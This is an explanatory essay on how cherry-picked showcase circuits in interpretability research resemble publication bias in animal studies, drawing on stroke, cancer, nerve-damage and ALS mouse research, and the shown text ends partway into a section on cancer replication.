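# Hand-picked circuits and publication bias: what animal research suggests about generalizing from interpretability case studies

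## How selecting results and examples can mislead

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A network learns its procedure from data and nobody writes it down, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find it. They report much of their work as case studies. A team picks one thing a model can do, such as continuing a sequence it has already seen, and traces that behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that the team says carries it out.

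Published circuits are mostly the clear ones, which is reasonable because a muddled circuit makes a poor illustration. Here, a "showcase circuit" means one that a paper presents in detail because it is clear and convincing, rather than one chosen at random. If most published examples are showcase circuits, what can a reader infer about other circuits?

Animal research faced a version of this question earlier and has had longer to measure the harm. The results selected there are treatment effects, and the criterion is usually statistical significance. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (2008) describes the general problem using a term from auctions, the winner's curse. When several oil firms estimate the size of the same reserve, their estimates average out near the truth, but the firm with the highest estimate bids the most, so the winner tends to overpay. This happens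 even when every estimate is honest and competent, because the auction selects the highest one. Publication also selects among results, so published effects tend to be overestimates too.

### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which does further processing at each position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small enough to study closely, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counted 32,491 connections between the model's parts, of which the median circuit in the study kept 200.

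The search for a circuit starts with a behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used one of the simplest behaviours available. The tokens A B C D appear in the prompt, then A B C appears again later, and the model should produce D. Each prompt also needs a corrupted version that lacks the clue, for instance one where the first A B C D never occurs.

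The next step is patching, which takes three runs of the model. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores every component's output, then does the same with the corrupted prompt. In the third run, the researcher uses the clean prompt again but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the model stops predicting D, that component mattered. The researcher can also do the reverse, putting one clean output into the corrupted run to see whether the model predicts D again. Patching is a form of ablation, which means switching off or replacing a component's output to see what changes. Other forms replace the output with zero or an average.

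Researchers find a candidate circuit by repeating this test on all the components and connections and keeping only the ones that matter. They did this by hand at first, but automated methods now do much of the work, for example by repeatedly deleting the connection whose removal has the smallest effect.

The last step is to measure faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For example, if the full model scored D above the alternatives by a margin of 4.0, and the circuit alone did so by 3.6, faithfulness would be 90%.

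A circuit's measured accuracy is less reliable than it looks. Makou and colleagues compared two ways of measuring it. One leaves intact only the connections that the search selected. The other, which most circuit studies use, leaves intact every outgoing connection of any component that the circuit draws on, and it raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that ablating everything outside the circuit also changes the conditions in which the remaining parts work. They show that the test can then rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

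A researcher looking for a circuit chooses the behaviour, the prompts, the kind of ablation, the cut-off for keeping a connection, and the version of the faithfulness test. Any of these choices can introduce selection. The effect of selection is easiest to see in a case where every quantity has a number.

### Ten animals per group

Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to ten rats, leaves ten others untreated, and compares the two groups on some test. The effect size is how large the difference between the groups is. A common measure is Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread among individual animals. A *d* of 0.5 means the treated rats do better on average by half a standard deviation.

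By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5% of the time when the drug does nothing. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Martić-Kehl, Schibli and Schubiger (2012) write in *Can animal data predict human outcome?* that studies conventionally aim for power of at least 80 to 90%, but that animal studies often fall short, partly because authorities ask for small groups on ethical grounds.

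Let the true effect be 0.5. With ten animals in each group, the standard two-sided test requires a *t* statistic of at least 2.10, and that translates directly into a minimum effect size:

*d* needed for significance = 2.10 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.94

An experiment that estimated the effect correctly, at 0.5, would therefore fail the test, as would one that estimated it at 0.8. An experiment passes only if chance pushes its estimate to nearly double the true effect or higher, which happens about 18.5% of the time (the study's power). Experiments that pass have an average estimate of about 1.24, roughly two and a half times the true effect.

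If a hundred laboratories ran this experiment and journals printed only the significant results, eighteen or nineteen papers would appear. A reader who averaged them all would get 1.24. Reading more papers would not correct the overestimate, because every one went through the same filter. This overestimate is called effect-size inflation, and it arises when only results that pass a significance threshold get reported. The filter is publication bias, the tendency for a study's result to influence whether it gets published.

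Gelman and Carlin, in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the amount of overestimation the exaggeration ratio. Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis*, calculate this ratio for a weaker effect, a *d* of 0.20 with 33 people per group. Power is 13%, and an estimated effect below 0.49 can't reach significance. The average significant estimate is 3.11 times the true effect, and about 2% of significant estimates point in the wrong direction.

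Using more animals would remove most of this inflation. With 64 per group, power to detect an effect of 0.5 rises to 80%, the smallest estimate that reaches significance drops to about 0.35, and the average significant estimate is about 0.56. The remaining inflation would lead few people to a wrong conclusion. Simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* show the same pattern for a true difference of 1.0. Significant results averaged 1.14 with sixteen observations per group, about 1.4 with eight, and about 1.8 with four.

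Groups of ten are ordinary in one well-studied field, rodent fear conditioning. In *Effect size and statistical power in the rodent fear conditioning literature*, Carneiro, Moulin and colleagues (2018) reviewed 410 experiments on how rodents learn to fear a signal or a place, and most used between 8 and 12 animals per group. Mean power to detect a *d* of 0.5 was 21%, but effects in this field are usually much larger than that, and mean power for a typical effect was 65%. The results still show some sign of the winner's curse. The average effect was 45.6% across all the significant experiments, but 37.2% across those with very high power, where exaggeration tends to be smaller.

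*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* (2026) compares small subsamples of human brain recordings with the full dataset. At a sample size of 30, 98.6% of the significant features showed effects more than five times too large. The paper measures effects as a share of variance, which grows with the square of the difference. Five times on that scale is a little over twice on the scale of Cohen's *d*, so the result is close to the rat example despite the larger figure.

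Selecting results can mislead even without misconduct. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* (Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton, 2020) simulated 40,000 honest comparisons between two groups of ten animals, with 10,000 at each of four levels of statistical power (80%, 50%, 20%, and 5%, the last with no real effect). It counted only the 15,471 significant results as published. The published effect sizes were too large at every power level where an effect existed, and exact repeats of the published studies would have reached significance only 60% of the time.

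### Ten prompts out of two hundred

In a parallel case for circuits, again with invented numbers, a team tries 200 prompts to learn how a model carries out some task. The analysis yields a clear mechanism for 50 of them, and a tangled result, a circuit with poor faithfulness, or nothing for the other 150. The team then writes a paper showing the ten best cases, each with a diagram.

The reader sees ten prompts and ten mechanisms. No sentence in the paper is false, but the reader could naturally conclude that this is how the model does the task, when the team found the mechanism in a quarter of its attempts.

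The error is in the implied prevalence, the share of a stated population (here, prompts) in which the mechanism is found. Readers would infer that the mechanism is found in 100% of prompts, but the true figure is 25%. This differs from what went wrong with the rats, because each of the ten circuits may be exactly as the paper describes it, with its faithfulness measured correctly.

If the team had drawn the ten prompts at random, ten out of ten would be excellent evidence that the mechanism is common. With 50 good prompts among 200, a random ten would contain two or three good ones on average, and the chance of getting ten is about one in two million. But the team chose the prompts, so it could have shown ten out of ten whether 10 or all 200 were good. The result is therefore no evidence that the mechanism is common, and is compatible with any prevalence from 5% to 100%.

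Readers of the rat study can at least guard against this problem, because the paper reports group sizes. With ten animals per group, an estimate below 0.94 cannot be significant, so anyone who knows this will treat an estimate of 1.1 with suspicion. Readers of the circuit paper can't make a similar check unless it reports how many cases were tried, including those that gave nothing worth showing. One sentence would be enough, such as "We tried 200 cases, 50 gave clear results, and we show the ten clearest."

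Even that sentence leaves out how the researchers defined a clear mechanism and how they chose what to put in the 200 prompts. If they settled on the definition after looking at the results, they could easily have counted 30 or 80 instead of 50. And if they wrote prompts of a kind they expected to work, then 25% is the prevalence among promising prompts and is weak evidence about ordinary text.

Each example can also mislead in the way the other does. The hundred rat laboratories also gave a false impression of how often the experiment works, since every published experiment succeeded but only one in five of those run did. And if the team with the 50 circuits published the ten with the highest faithfulness, readers will overestimate how well such circuits usually account for the model's behaviour.

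### What a paper claims and what someone selected

Much of the confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. There are at least three distinct claims: that a mechanism or effect exists, that it has a particular strength, and that it occurs with a particular frequency.

A single good case can show that something occurs at least once, however many failures came before it. A circuit study often supports this kind of claim better than a small drug experiment does, because anyone who has the model can run the same ablation on the same prompt and see whether the behaviour breaks. A significant result from a small experiment lacks this check and may not reflect a real effect at all. *An investigation of the false discovery rate* gives the example of a field in which one in ten of the tested effects is real. In that field, 36% of significant results are false when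 experiments have 80% power, and about 70% are false when power is 20%.

To judge how strong a case is, we need a measurement that wasn't used to decide whether to show it. Drug studies use the effect size. The nearest equivalent for a circuit is faithfulness, which has the weaknesses that Makou and Geng and their colleagues describe.

Measuring how common a mechanism is requires choosing a population, such as prompts or models, and knowing how many cases were examined. A mechanism might be common across prompts but peculiar to one model, or the other way round. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, points out that researchers who identify a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, in a copy trained from a different random starting point, or at earlier stages of training. Makou and colleagues list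 several studies that found similar circuits across model sizes or model families, but each circuit has to be checked separately, because even good evidence for it in one model does not show that it exists elsewhere.

Selection, for its part, can happen at three points.

Researchers choose which behaviour, prompt and model to study, and critics who accuse circuit research of cherry-picking usually mean this choice. Choosing a tractable case is a good way to test whether a method can work at all, and it doesn't weaken the claim that such a circuit exists. It does the most damage to claims about how common such circuits are.

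Researchers also select which analysis to use. In statistics, the notorious form of this selection is p-hacking, which *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (Ellis, 2022) describes as using the flexibility of an analysis to get a significant result. That flexibility exists even when no one abuses it. Ellis cites a study in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain-imaging data. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and their results varied widely.

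Mahale ran a similar test on circuits, working alone and using a computer in place of the 70 teams. The study took one model (GPT-2 small) and one task, and varied search settings such as the method, the type of ablation and the evaluation metric, using only options from published work. Mahale fixed the plan in writing before the main run. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a plain statement about which layers mattered most and how widely the work was spread. Two of these analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The early layers mattered most in the most common statement (41.1%), and the late layers did in the second most common (28.5%).

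Part of that disagreement is about circuit size. When size was held fixed and left out of the statement, pairs of analyses still disagreed about 27% of the time. At a given size, the circuits agreed with one another more than random circuits did, so they were not just noise. These results come from a single task in a small, old model. Still, a researcher who ran one defensible analysis and published it could not have known how many other defensible analyses reached different conclusions.

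Makou and colleagues suggest that different circuit diagrams can describe the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five models, changing only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits looked different but did the same job. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the performance. Mahale tested this explanation on the GPT-2 circuits and rejected it, finding almost no relation between what the different circuits did. Both results may be right, since Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly varied the method. Neither result justifies treating one published diagram as the only possible account of how the model does the task.

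Finally, researchers choose whether to write up a study at all. The results that go unpublished are mostly negative, meaning that an expected effect, mechanism or advantage did not appear. In animal research, the number of unpublished studies can be roughly estimated because ethics committees keep lists of what they approved. Ellis reports that researchers at the University Medical Center Utrecht completed 67 animal protocols approved in 2008 and 2009, but only 31 led to a paper. Papers and conference abstracts together accounted for 1,471 of the 5,590 animals used.

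A low publication rate does not prove bias because, as Ellis says, some of those animals will have been used in pilot work or to test equipment. But when a survey asked animal researchers why experiments go unpublished, the top reason was the lack of a significant difference. By one estimate, publication bias accounts for about a third of the benefit reported in animal research on stroke. Nobody can make an equivalent estimate for circuits, because a failed circuit search needs no committee's approval and uses no animals, so it usually leaves no public record to count.

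## Stroke drugs in animals: the effect of unpublished experiments

Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010) estimated the effect of publication bias on animal stroke research in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*. They used the database of CAMARADES, a collaboration founded in 2004 to pool the results of animal experiments. By August 2008, the database held systematic reviews of 16 stroke treatments, including cooling, stem cells and the clot-dissolving drug tPA. (In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question using rules set in advance.) The reviews covered 1,359 experiments on 19,956 animals, from 525 sources. The paper's main text lists 514 publications and 11 unpublished communications, although its abstract describes all 525 as publications.

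In a typical experiment, a researcher blocks an artery in each animal's brain, treats some of the animals, and later measures the infarct, the tissue that died for lack of blood. Efficacy is the percentage by which the treatment shrinks the infarct. If untreated rats lose 200 cubic millimetres of brain and treated rats lose 140, efficacy is 30%.

Almost every publication reported a significant finding. Ten (2%) found no significant effect on infarct size, and six of those (1.2% of all publications) had no other significant finding either. The paper's discussion section gives 2.2%, which matches neither figure.

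These numbers are a little less suspicious than they look, because the average publication contained 2.6 experiments and only one had to reach significance. If each experiment had an 80% chance of doing so, a publication with three experiments would have no significant results less than 1% of the time. But if the chance were 50%, at least 16% of publications should have had none. Sena and colleagues say that the vast majority of animal studies are substantially underpowered, and if they are right, 2% is far too few.

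### Inferring experiments that nobody published

Sena and colleagues could not see the missing experiments, so they looked for the gap these would leave in the published results. All three of their methods use each experiment's estimated effect and its standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the true effect by chance.

The simplest way to check for unpublished experiments is a funnel plot. Each experiment is a dot, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its precision (1 divided by the standard error) on the vertical axis. Precise experiments sit near the true effect at the top, while imprecise ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. Chance produces overestimates as often as underestimates, so the two sides of the funnel should look alike if no experiments are missing.

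Selection for significance, the filter from the rat example, removes part of one side of the funnel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment really shrinks infarcts by 24%. Nearly all experiments with a standard error of 5 points reach significance. With a standard error of 15 points, only 36% do, and the average estimate among those is about 40%. If the rest go unpublished, the low estimates are missing from the bottom of the funnel.

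People are bad at judging this by eye. Afonso, Ramirez-Campillo and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Misinterpreting and Misusing “Publication Bias” in Meta-analyses*, cite a test in which 41 medical researchers looked at funnel plots of ten studies each and judged only 52.5% of them correctly. Egger regression replaces the eye with a straight line:

effect ÷ standard error = *a* + *b* × (1 ÷ standard error)

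Multiplying both sides by the standard error makes this easier to read:

effect = *b* + *a* × standard error

Here *b* is the effect that a perfectly precise experiment would find, and *a* is how fast the estimates grow as experiments get less precise. In a symmetrical funnel, *a* is zero. In the invented example, the published averages were 24% at a standard error of 5 and 40% at a standard error of 15, so *a* is about 1.6. (That makes *b* about 16, well below the true 24, so in this case the line detects the problem but overcorrects for it.)

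Trim-and-fill also estimates what is missing. The analyst removes the experiments that contribute most to the lopsidedness, usually imprecise ones with large effects, then recalculates the average and repeats the process until the rest are roughly symmetric around the average. The analyst then puts the removed experiments back and gives each an invented partner with the same standard error and an effect equally far on the other side of the recalculated average. If that average is 24% and a removed experiment found 60%, its partner gets −12%. The number of partners is the estimate of how many experiments are missing, and the average of the enlarged set is the adjusted effect.

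### From 31.3% to 23.8%

Across all the experiments, trim-and-fill added 214 hypothetical results to stand in for missing experiments, which lowered average efficacy from 31.3% to 23.8%. Sena and colleagues estimate that the missing experiments used about 3,600 animals.

The 7.5-point drop in efficacy is about a quarter of the reported figure and about a third of the adjusted one, so the abstract isn't quite right to say that publication bias might account for around one-third of the reported efficacy. Similarly, the 214 missing experiments are 16% of the number that the reviewers found, but 14% (one in seven) of the total when the missing ones are included. Weaver's news report on the study, *Animal studies paint misleading picture*, describes the 30% as an overestimate of the likelihood that a treatment works. It is an overestimate of how strongly treatments work, and a treatment still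 works if its effect is a quarter smaller than reported.

The average also hides large differences among treatments. The apparent effect of estrogens fell by more than half, from 26.7% to 11.9%, while that of melatonin fell only from 42.1% to 41.0% and that of tPA from 22.5% to 19.9%. Sena and colleagues warn against taking the adjusted figure for any single treatment as its true effect, partly because most of the individual reviews are too small.

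The methods gave different results for how widespread the problem was. Egger regression gave a positive *a* and significant asymmetry for all 16 treatments, while trim-and-fill gave signs of missing experiments for only ten. One explanation is that trim-and-fill needs more data. The ten treatments had a median of 27 publications, and the other six had a median of 10.5. But this can't fully explain the difference, because stem cells were among the other six despite having 112 experiments, and six of the ten treatments that trim-and-fill did adjust had fewer than that.

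### Other reasons for a lopsided funnel

The main objection is that a funnel plot can be lopsided even when no studies are missing. Afonso and colleagues list other possible causes: real differences between studies, the choice of effect measure, statistical artefacts, chance, and fraud. They call trim-and-fill's use of invented studies to balance the plot a "daring assumption". A recent tutorial, *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, says that funnel plots and Egger regression detect a pattern in which smaller studies show larger effects, but cannot directly detect the suppression of null results.

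A small clinical trial may show a larger effect even without publication bias, for example because it enrolled sicker patients who had more to gain from the treatment. Sena and colleagues argue that this does not apply to their animal experiments, which are nearly all small and differ in precision mostly because of biological variability and measurement error. They also checked whether the less precise experiments were the badly run ones, and found no relationship between precision and methodological quality. They analysed only infarct size, to rule out an effect from mixing different outcomes.

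These are reasonable answers, but the first is mostly assertion. Experiments on a single drug can differ in dose, timing and species, and any of these could be correlated with precision. Sena and colleagues argue that such differences probably make their estimate too low, because they included tests of ineffective doses and late treatment, some of which were imprecise.

Pooling 16 different treatments could also make the funnel plot lopsided, even without publication bias, if the treatments with larger effects had noisier experiments. This seems to have had little effect on the estimated number of missing experiments. The separate estimates for each treatment add up to 205, close to the pooled estimate of 214.

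There is also some evidence that researchers don't always hold back negative results. Sena and colleagues cite a study by Timmer and colleagues of abstracts submitted to a gastroenterology conference. Among the basic science studies, the publication rate was unrelated to whether the result was positive, neutral or negative.

*Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* (Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues, 2017) tested for statistical artefacts by simulating sets of small experiments with none missing. Sena and Malcolm Macleod worked on both this paper and the stroke paper. When effects were measured as in the stroke paper, as a percentage of the damage in untreated animals, Egger regression wrongly indicated missing experiments about 6% of the time. At that rate, it would flag about one of the 16 stroke treatments by chance, but Sena and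 colleagues found that it flagged all 16.

Trim-and-fill did less well in the simulations. Even with a measure that doesn't distort the funnel, it added about 7% more studies on average when none were missing. For 1,359 experiments that would be about 95, a large part of the 214 it estimated were missing. The adjusted averages in these simulations still matched the true effect, so this casts more doubt on the number of missing experiments than on the drop in efficacy.

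So neither 214 nor 23.8% is reliable as an exact figure. There is much stronger evidence that less precise experiments reported larger effects across many treatments. Unpublished results are the most natural explanation in a field where 98% of publications report a significant effect on the main outcome.

### A cancer drug and chemotherapy pain

Two later reviews used trim-and-fill in other areas of animal research. *A meta-analysis of threats to valid clinical inference in preclinical research* (Henderson, Demko and colleagues, 2015) examined sunitinib, a drug used against several cancers. Of the 332 experiments it found on tumour size, 174 were reported too poorly to calculate an effect size. In the other 158, the drug shrank tumours by an average of 1.8 standard deviations compared with untreated animals. Trim-and-fill reduced this to 1.3, and the paper puts the overestimate at 45%. The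 overestimate was 52% for breast cancer and 11% for high-grade glioma, a brain cancer. There was no sign of one for kidney cancer, where sunitinib is highly active in patients.

Sunitinib had a significant effect against every type of cancer it was tested on, which Henderson and colleagues say "strains credulity". These included small cell lung cancer, against which the drug later proved inactive in a trial with patients.

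*Animal models of chemotherapy-induced peripheral neuropathy* (Currie, Angel-Scott and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 337 publications on nerve damage from chemotherapy. Some experiments gave animals chemotherapy to cause the damage, and others tested drugs to relieve it. Adjusting for unpublished experiments cut the drugs' apparent benefit by 28%. It cut the effect of chemotherapy on pain by 30%, and its effect on other behaviour, such as movement and memory, by 56%. The evidence for the 56% figure is the weakest, because it comes from only 88 comparisons and Egger regression found no significant asymmetry in them. The smallest set, 43 comparisons of how drugs affected other behaviour, needed no adjustment.

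The published percentages for the three fields are not directly comparable, because those for stroke and sunitinib are shares of the adjusted effect, while those for nerve damage are shares of the reported effect. The table gives both.

| Experiments | Cut, as a share of the reported effect | Overestimate, as a share of the adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke treatments, infarct size | 24% | 31% |
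| Sunitinib, tumour size | 31% | 45% |
| Drugs for nerve damage, pain | 28% | 39% |
| Chemotherapy, pain | 30% | 42% |
| Chemotherapy, other behaviour | 56% | 129% |

Apart from the last row, the results look strikingly similar, but there is a catch. Both of the later reviews measured effects in standard deviations, and Zwetsloot and colleagues found that this can produce a lopsided funnel by itself. The usual formula for the standard error of such an effect includes the effect:

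standard error = √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + *d*² ÷ (2(*n*₁ + *n*₂)))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes and *d* is the effect. With ten animals per group, an estimated effect of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.45, and an estimated effect of 2 has a standard error of 0.55. Larger estimates therefore look less precise even when the experiments are the same size, which is the pattern people take for publication bias.

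Zwetsloot and colleagues simulated sets of 300 small experiments with a true effect of 1 and no experiments missing. Egger regression wrongly indicated publication bias in every set, and trim-and-fill reduced the average effect to 0.80. They also reanalysed five published reviews of animal research that had reported asymmetric funnel plots, basing precision on the number of animals instead. The asymmetry disappeared in three of the five.

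A false cut of 20% is uncomfortably close to the 31% for sunitinib. Henderson and colleagues published before this warning, and if they plotted their data in the usual way, much of their 45% could be an artefact. The nerve-damage figures are probably less affected, because Currie and colleagues published after the warning and one of their figure captions refers to the square root of the number of animals, which suggests that they used the remedy. The stroke estimate doesn't have this problem, because it uses percentages of the damage in untreated animals.

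### NXY-059

Researchers can check the statistics against real unpublished experiments for one of the 16 stroke treatments, NXY-059. This drug neutralizes free radicals, reactive molecules that help to kill brain cells after a stroke. Across nine publications, covering 29 experiments and 408 animals, its average efficacy was between 43 and 44%. *Neuroprotection for Stroke* reports that the drug protected marmosets as well as rodents and met all the STAIR criteria, a checklist that researchers and drug companies had drawn up for deciding which stroke drugs should be tested in humans.

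The first large trial, SAINT I, found a small but significant benefit. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports the second, which enrolled 3,306 patients to confirm the benefit. After 90 days, patients who received the drug were no less disabled than those who received a placebo.

Macleod, van der Worp and colleagues (2008) re-examined the animal studies in *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*. They knew of neutral or negative experiments that researchers had submitted to journals but could not publish, but they had too few publications to test statistically for publication bias. They did find a large difference linked to study quality, with efficacy of 20.3% in studies that reported assigning animals to groups at random and 52.8% in the rest.

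Bath, Gray and colleagues (2009) then obtained data for *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke* from the manufacturer, AstraZeneca, and from the original researchers. They assembled 15 studies with 585 animals. Four of the studies had never been published, and two of those four were neutral, according to Sena and colleagues.

Two of the four unpublished experiments were neutral, compared with 2% of publications in the whole stroke database, though four is a very small sample. Trim-and-fill had added no missing experiments for NXY-059. Some experiments may therefore be missing even when the method detects none, especially if the analysis includes only 29.

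Bath and colleagues still concluded that NXY-059 protected animals' brains after they included the unpublished studies, though bias may have exaggerated how well. Even this qualified conclusion may be too favorable, because *Neuroprotection in Acute Ischemic Stroke* mentions later experiments by Antonic and colleagues in which the drug failed to protect.

If the effect in animals was real, the drug may have failed in patients for other reasons. Macleod and colleagues point out that half the animals in their review received the drug within 145 minutes of the stroke, while patients in the second trial waited 228 minutes on average. High blood pressure was also more common in the patients (77%) than in the animals (7%), and the drug worked less well in rats that had it. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, a recent review, concludes that the trial ruled out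 this molecule at this dose and timing in these patients, but did not settle whether free radicals matter in stroke.

### Five hundred treatments

Van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010), in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*, counted about 500 treatments that, like NXY-059, had reportedly helped animals with strokes. Only two had proved effective in patients: aspirin, and tPA given very early. They attributed this to several causes. Some clinical trials were too small or started treatment too late, many animal experiments lacked basic safeguards such as randomisation and blinding, and young, healthy animals are poor stand-ins for stroke patients. Unpublished neutral results also made the evidence as a whole look better than it was.

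Publication bias as large as Sena and colleagues estimate could not have produced this record alone. A treatment that shrinks infarcts by 24% instead of 31% would still be well worth having if it did the same in people. Bias may have inflated the effects of some treatments by much more than the average, as it seems to have done for estrogens, but the size of the effect in animals was a poor guide to whether a treatment would help patients. tPA, which does help patients, had one of the smallest average effects of the 16 treatments even before adjustment, at 22.5%, and NXY-059 had the second largest.

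## ALS drugs in mice: retests with larger groups

Sena and colleagues used published results to estimate what the unpublished ones would have shown. A more direct check is to repeat the published experiments with more animals and report every result. Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008), in *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, did this for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that paralyses people by killing the nerve cells that control their muscles.

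Mutations in the SOD1 gene cause about 3% of ALS cases. The standard mouse for testing ALS drugs carries 23 copies of a mutant human SOD1 gene and dies at about 134 days. By 2008, at least 50 publications had described treatments that prolonged its life. Only one of them, riluzole, had also worked in patients, and it extends their lives by perhaps two months.

Scott's team, at the ALS Therapy Development Institute in Massachusetts, screened more than 70 drugs over five years, using 18,000 mice in 221 studies. The team expected to confirm the published benefits and use them as a benchmark for new drugs. Instead, no drug had a statistically significant effect on survival.

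That result is a little surprising, even if none of the drugs work. If 70 useless drugs each get one test at the 5% threshold, three or four should look significant by chance, and the probability that none will is about 3%. But the team tested several drugs more than once and pooled the results, which would have removed some false positives.

### Drug trials without a drug

The team wrote a program that simulated drug trials to find out how large an effect chance could produce. It drew the lifespans of untreated mice at random from the institute's records, labelled some "treated" and the others "control", and compared the two averages. No mouse had received a drug, so any difference was due to chance. The team counted a difference of more than 5% in either direction as an apparent effect, because papers rarely report smaller ones. The program simulated each study design 5,000 times.

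With four mice per group and no exclusions, 58% of the imaginary trials showed an apparent effect. About half of those would have looked like a benefit.

Much of this noise came from mice that should not have been in the comparison. About 10% of the institute's mice died of something other than ALS, such as an infection or an injection injury, at an average age of 100 days. Another 2.6% had lost some copies of the mutant gene and lived 195 days on average. One such mouse in a group of ten raises the group's average lifespan by about six days, or 4.6%, almost enough to count as an apparent effect.

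Littermates also tend to die at similar ages, so a group with several siblings provides less information than a group of the same size drawn from different litters. Females outlive males by about four days, but this difference added surprisingly little noise.

Excluding mice with missing gene copies lowered the rate of apparent effects from 58% to 54%. Also excluding deaths from other causes lowered it to 36%, and matching littermates across the two groups lowered it further to 30%.

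A short calculation gives nearly the same answer as the program. Mice that died of ALS had an average lifespan of 134 days, with a standard deviation of 10. For two groups of *n* mice, the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

10 × √(1/*n* + 1/*n*) days

With four mice per group, the standard error of the difference between group means is 7.1 days. A difference of 6.7 days (5% of 134) counts as an apparent effect, and chance alone produces one at least that large about 34% of the time, close to the program's 36%. The figure falls to about 13% with ten mice per group and about 2% with 24.

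Scott and colleagues recommend at least 24 mice per group, half male and half female, with littermates matched across the groups. They also recommend blinding everyone involved and excluding the two kinds of misleading mice. The exclusions are necessary even with larger groups, because without them, more than 5% of the imaginary trials showed an apparent effect with 50 mice per group.

The figure of 24 applies to the genetically mixed strain that the team studied. *Oxaloacetate treatment preserves motor function in SOD1G93A mice* used an inbred strain in which males and females live equally long. It followed a later guideline that recommends at least 12 animals of a single sex.

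The team then compared 81 published effects with the largest ones its program had produced for groups of the same size, and 69 were no larger. Chance could therefore have produced those 69 effects, but the comparison doesn't show that it probably did. For 24 of them, chance could have done so only if the original researchers had failed to exclude the misleading mice. Most of the papers did not discuss exclusions, so we can't tell whether their researchers had excluded those mice.

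Noise also makes a drug look harmful as often as it makes one look helpful. If noise explains most of the published benefits, many experiments must have made drugs look harmful and gone unreported. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* considers it unlikely that chance and a bias towards positive reports explain so many modest benefits. It suggests that the mouse may be a good model only of the ALS that SOD1 mutations cause, which would explain why drugs that help the mouse fail in most patients. If so, the benefits should reappear when the drugs are retested in the same mouse model.

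### Eight drugs, tested again

Scott and colleagues give detailed results for eight drugs that other researchers had reported to prolong the mouse's life. The table shows the largest published effect for each drug and the result of the retest.

| Drug | Published gain in lifespan (mice per group) | Gain in the retest (mice per group) |
|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 49% (24–28) | 1.9% (40) |
| Celecoxib | 25% (27–28) | 0.5% (90) |
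| Sodium phenylbutyrate | 21.9% (20) | −0.2% (24) |
| Creatine | 19.8% (12) | 0.7% (40) |
| Thalidomide | 16% (10–12) | −1.9% (24) |
| Minocycline | 15.8% (7) | −0.6% (48) |
| Ceftriaxone | 10.7% (20) | 1.0% (63) |
| Riluzole | 10.4% (8) | 2.0% (40) |

(For sodium phenylbutyrate, the paper prints a change of −1.75%, but its average lifespans of 132.6 and 132.4 days give −0.2%.)

None of the retest results was significant, although each retest had more than 90% power to detect the published effect. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline had also failed in clinical trials.

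Riluzole is harder to interpret because it does help patients a little. Scott and colleagues point out that even groups of more than 50 mice would be too small to show a benefit if the drug prolongs a mouse's life by only about 1%. They calculate that reliably detecting the 3% difference between males and females takes more than 200 mice per group. The retests are therefore good evidence against gains of 10% or more, but they can't rule out a small benefit. The original riluzole studies had about ten mice per group and barely reached significance, with best *p*-values of 0.037 and 0.049, so they probably exaggerated any real effect.

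### Power and replication in other fields

Small groups are also common outside ALS research. Button and colleagues (2013) treated the pooled effect in each of 49 neuroscience meta-analyses as the true effect and calculated how much power the individual studies had to detect it. The median was 21%, close to the 18.5% in the example of the ten rats. National Geographic reports that the team found a median power of 18 to 31% for 40 studies of rats in mazes.

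Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed all 730 studies in the 49 meta-analyses and found a similar median power, 23%. Power varied widely, from a median of 11% in studies of candidate genes to 50% in psychology. Some of the meta-analyses found no effect, and a study can't have much power to detect an effect that is close to zero. Without those meta-analyses, the median rose to 30%. However, publication bias inflates pooled effects, which makes power look higher than it is.

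The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology measured the exaggeration directly by repeating experiments from prominent papers published between 2010 and 2012. Experts reviewed each protocol in advance, and independent laboratories ran the experiments. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on 50 experiments from 23 papers, which yielded 158 effects.

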